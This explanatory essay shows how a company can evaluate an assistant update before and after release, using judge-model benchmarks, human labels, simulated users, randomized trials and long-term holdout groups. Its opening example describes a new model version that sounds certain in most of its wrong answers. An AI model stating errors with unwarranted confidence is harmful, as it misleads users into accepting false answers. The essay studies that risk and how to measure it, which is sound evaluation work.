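The company starts with a benchmark in which both versions answer the same questions and a judge model labels how certain each reply sounds. The old version is wrong on 10% of questions and sounds certain in 40% of those errors. The new one is wrong on 8% but sounds certain in 70% of them. Although the new version is more accurate, it makes 56 confident errors per 1,000 questions, compared with 40 for the old one. This is a worrying change in the assistant's behaviour, and the company could reasonably fix the wording before going further, but the result doesn't establish that people will accept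 more errors. Finding no difference on the benchmark wouldn't have ruled out a rise in accepted errors either, since users might trust the new version for a reason the judge didn't score.

Because a judge's mistakes can differ between versions, the company also needs people to label a sample of replies from each. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a judge rates 90% of the old version's good replies as good, but only 87% of the new version's. A true improvement of 2 points then appears as a decline of a quarter of a point.

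Schultzberg proposes a rule that uses a change's benchmark score to decide whether to release it, drop it or send it to a trial. To set the thresholds, a company needs a record of the benchmark scores of comparable past changes and their effects on users. In his hypothetical example, the benchmark explains 60% of the variation in effects on users, and the company accepts a 10% risk of error. Under the rule, it would release 14% of changes without a trial, drop 6% and send the other 80% to a trial. He also tried the rule on 183 of the Upworthy tests, using a judge that scored how clearly a headline described its article. The scores explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, so the rule sent every change to a trial.

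Next, simulated users hold thousands of conversations with both versions about topics such as tax, medicines and home repairs. Any dangerous reply in the transcripts is a defect to fix, and if simulated users rarely challenge errors about tax, that topic deserves attention in the trial. A reassuring result doesn't rule out harm, so the trial also includes a random selection of the other topics.

In the trial, the company randomly assigns 700 people to each version and shows each person one wrong answer during a harmless task. People accept 30% of the old version's errors and 32% of the new version's. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 6.8. The interval excludes a rise of 10 points but not one of 5, so the new version hasn't met the company's condition.

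The company could add simulated answers to narrow the interval. Chen and colleagues show that with two separate groups, the correction reduces the variance in each according to that group's own correlation. With a correlation of 0.3 in both and a very large simulated sample, the interval would run from −2.6 to 6.6, which still includes 5. If the difference stayed at 2 points, the company would need about 1,825 people per group to exclude a rise of 5, or about 1,660 with the correction. The simulation would reduce the total number of people needed by about 330, which may be worthwhile if the simulator already exists. *Large Language Models* describes simulated subjects as a way to "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones.

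If the larger trial excludes a rise of 5 points, it does so only for one session, these tasks and these participants. Suppose that after release, the company keeps a random tenth of consenting users on the old version for six months. Every month, it asks a sample from each group to do a short task in which some of the assistant's answers are wrong, and explains the errors afterwards. If acceptance climbs from 32% to 45% among users of the new version but stays at 30% among users of the old one, the company has found an effect of long use that the trial couldn't have detected. If the two groups stay level, the company can rule out a large average effect over six months, but not serious harm to a few people.

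The company can't keep using the same human data indefinitely. It needs fresh labels for each new judge or new version of the assistant. It also needs fresh human answers before it corrects an estimate with a new simulator, or with an old one when the company starts serving a different group of users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a trial and treating the findings as specific to that configuration. By that standard, a later version that behaves differently needs its own trial, though the company might accept a smaller one if the change resembles several it has already tested.

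The company still needs human data after the benchmark proves successful. If it trusts the scores enough to release small changes without a trial, it stops learning how those changes affect users. Trials would continue only for changes with middling scores, so the scores could stop predicting effects on users without anyone noticing. Schultzberg proposes picking some high-scoring changes at random and testing them in a trial anyway.
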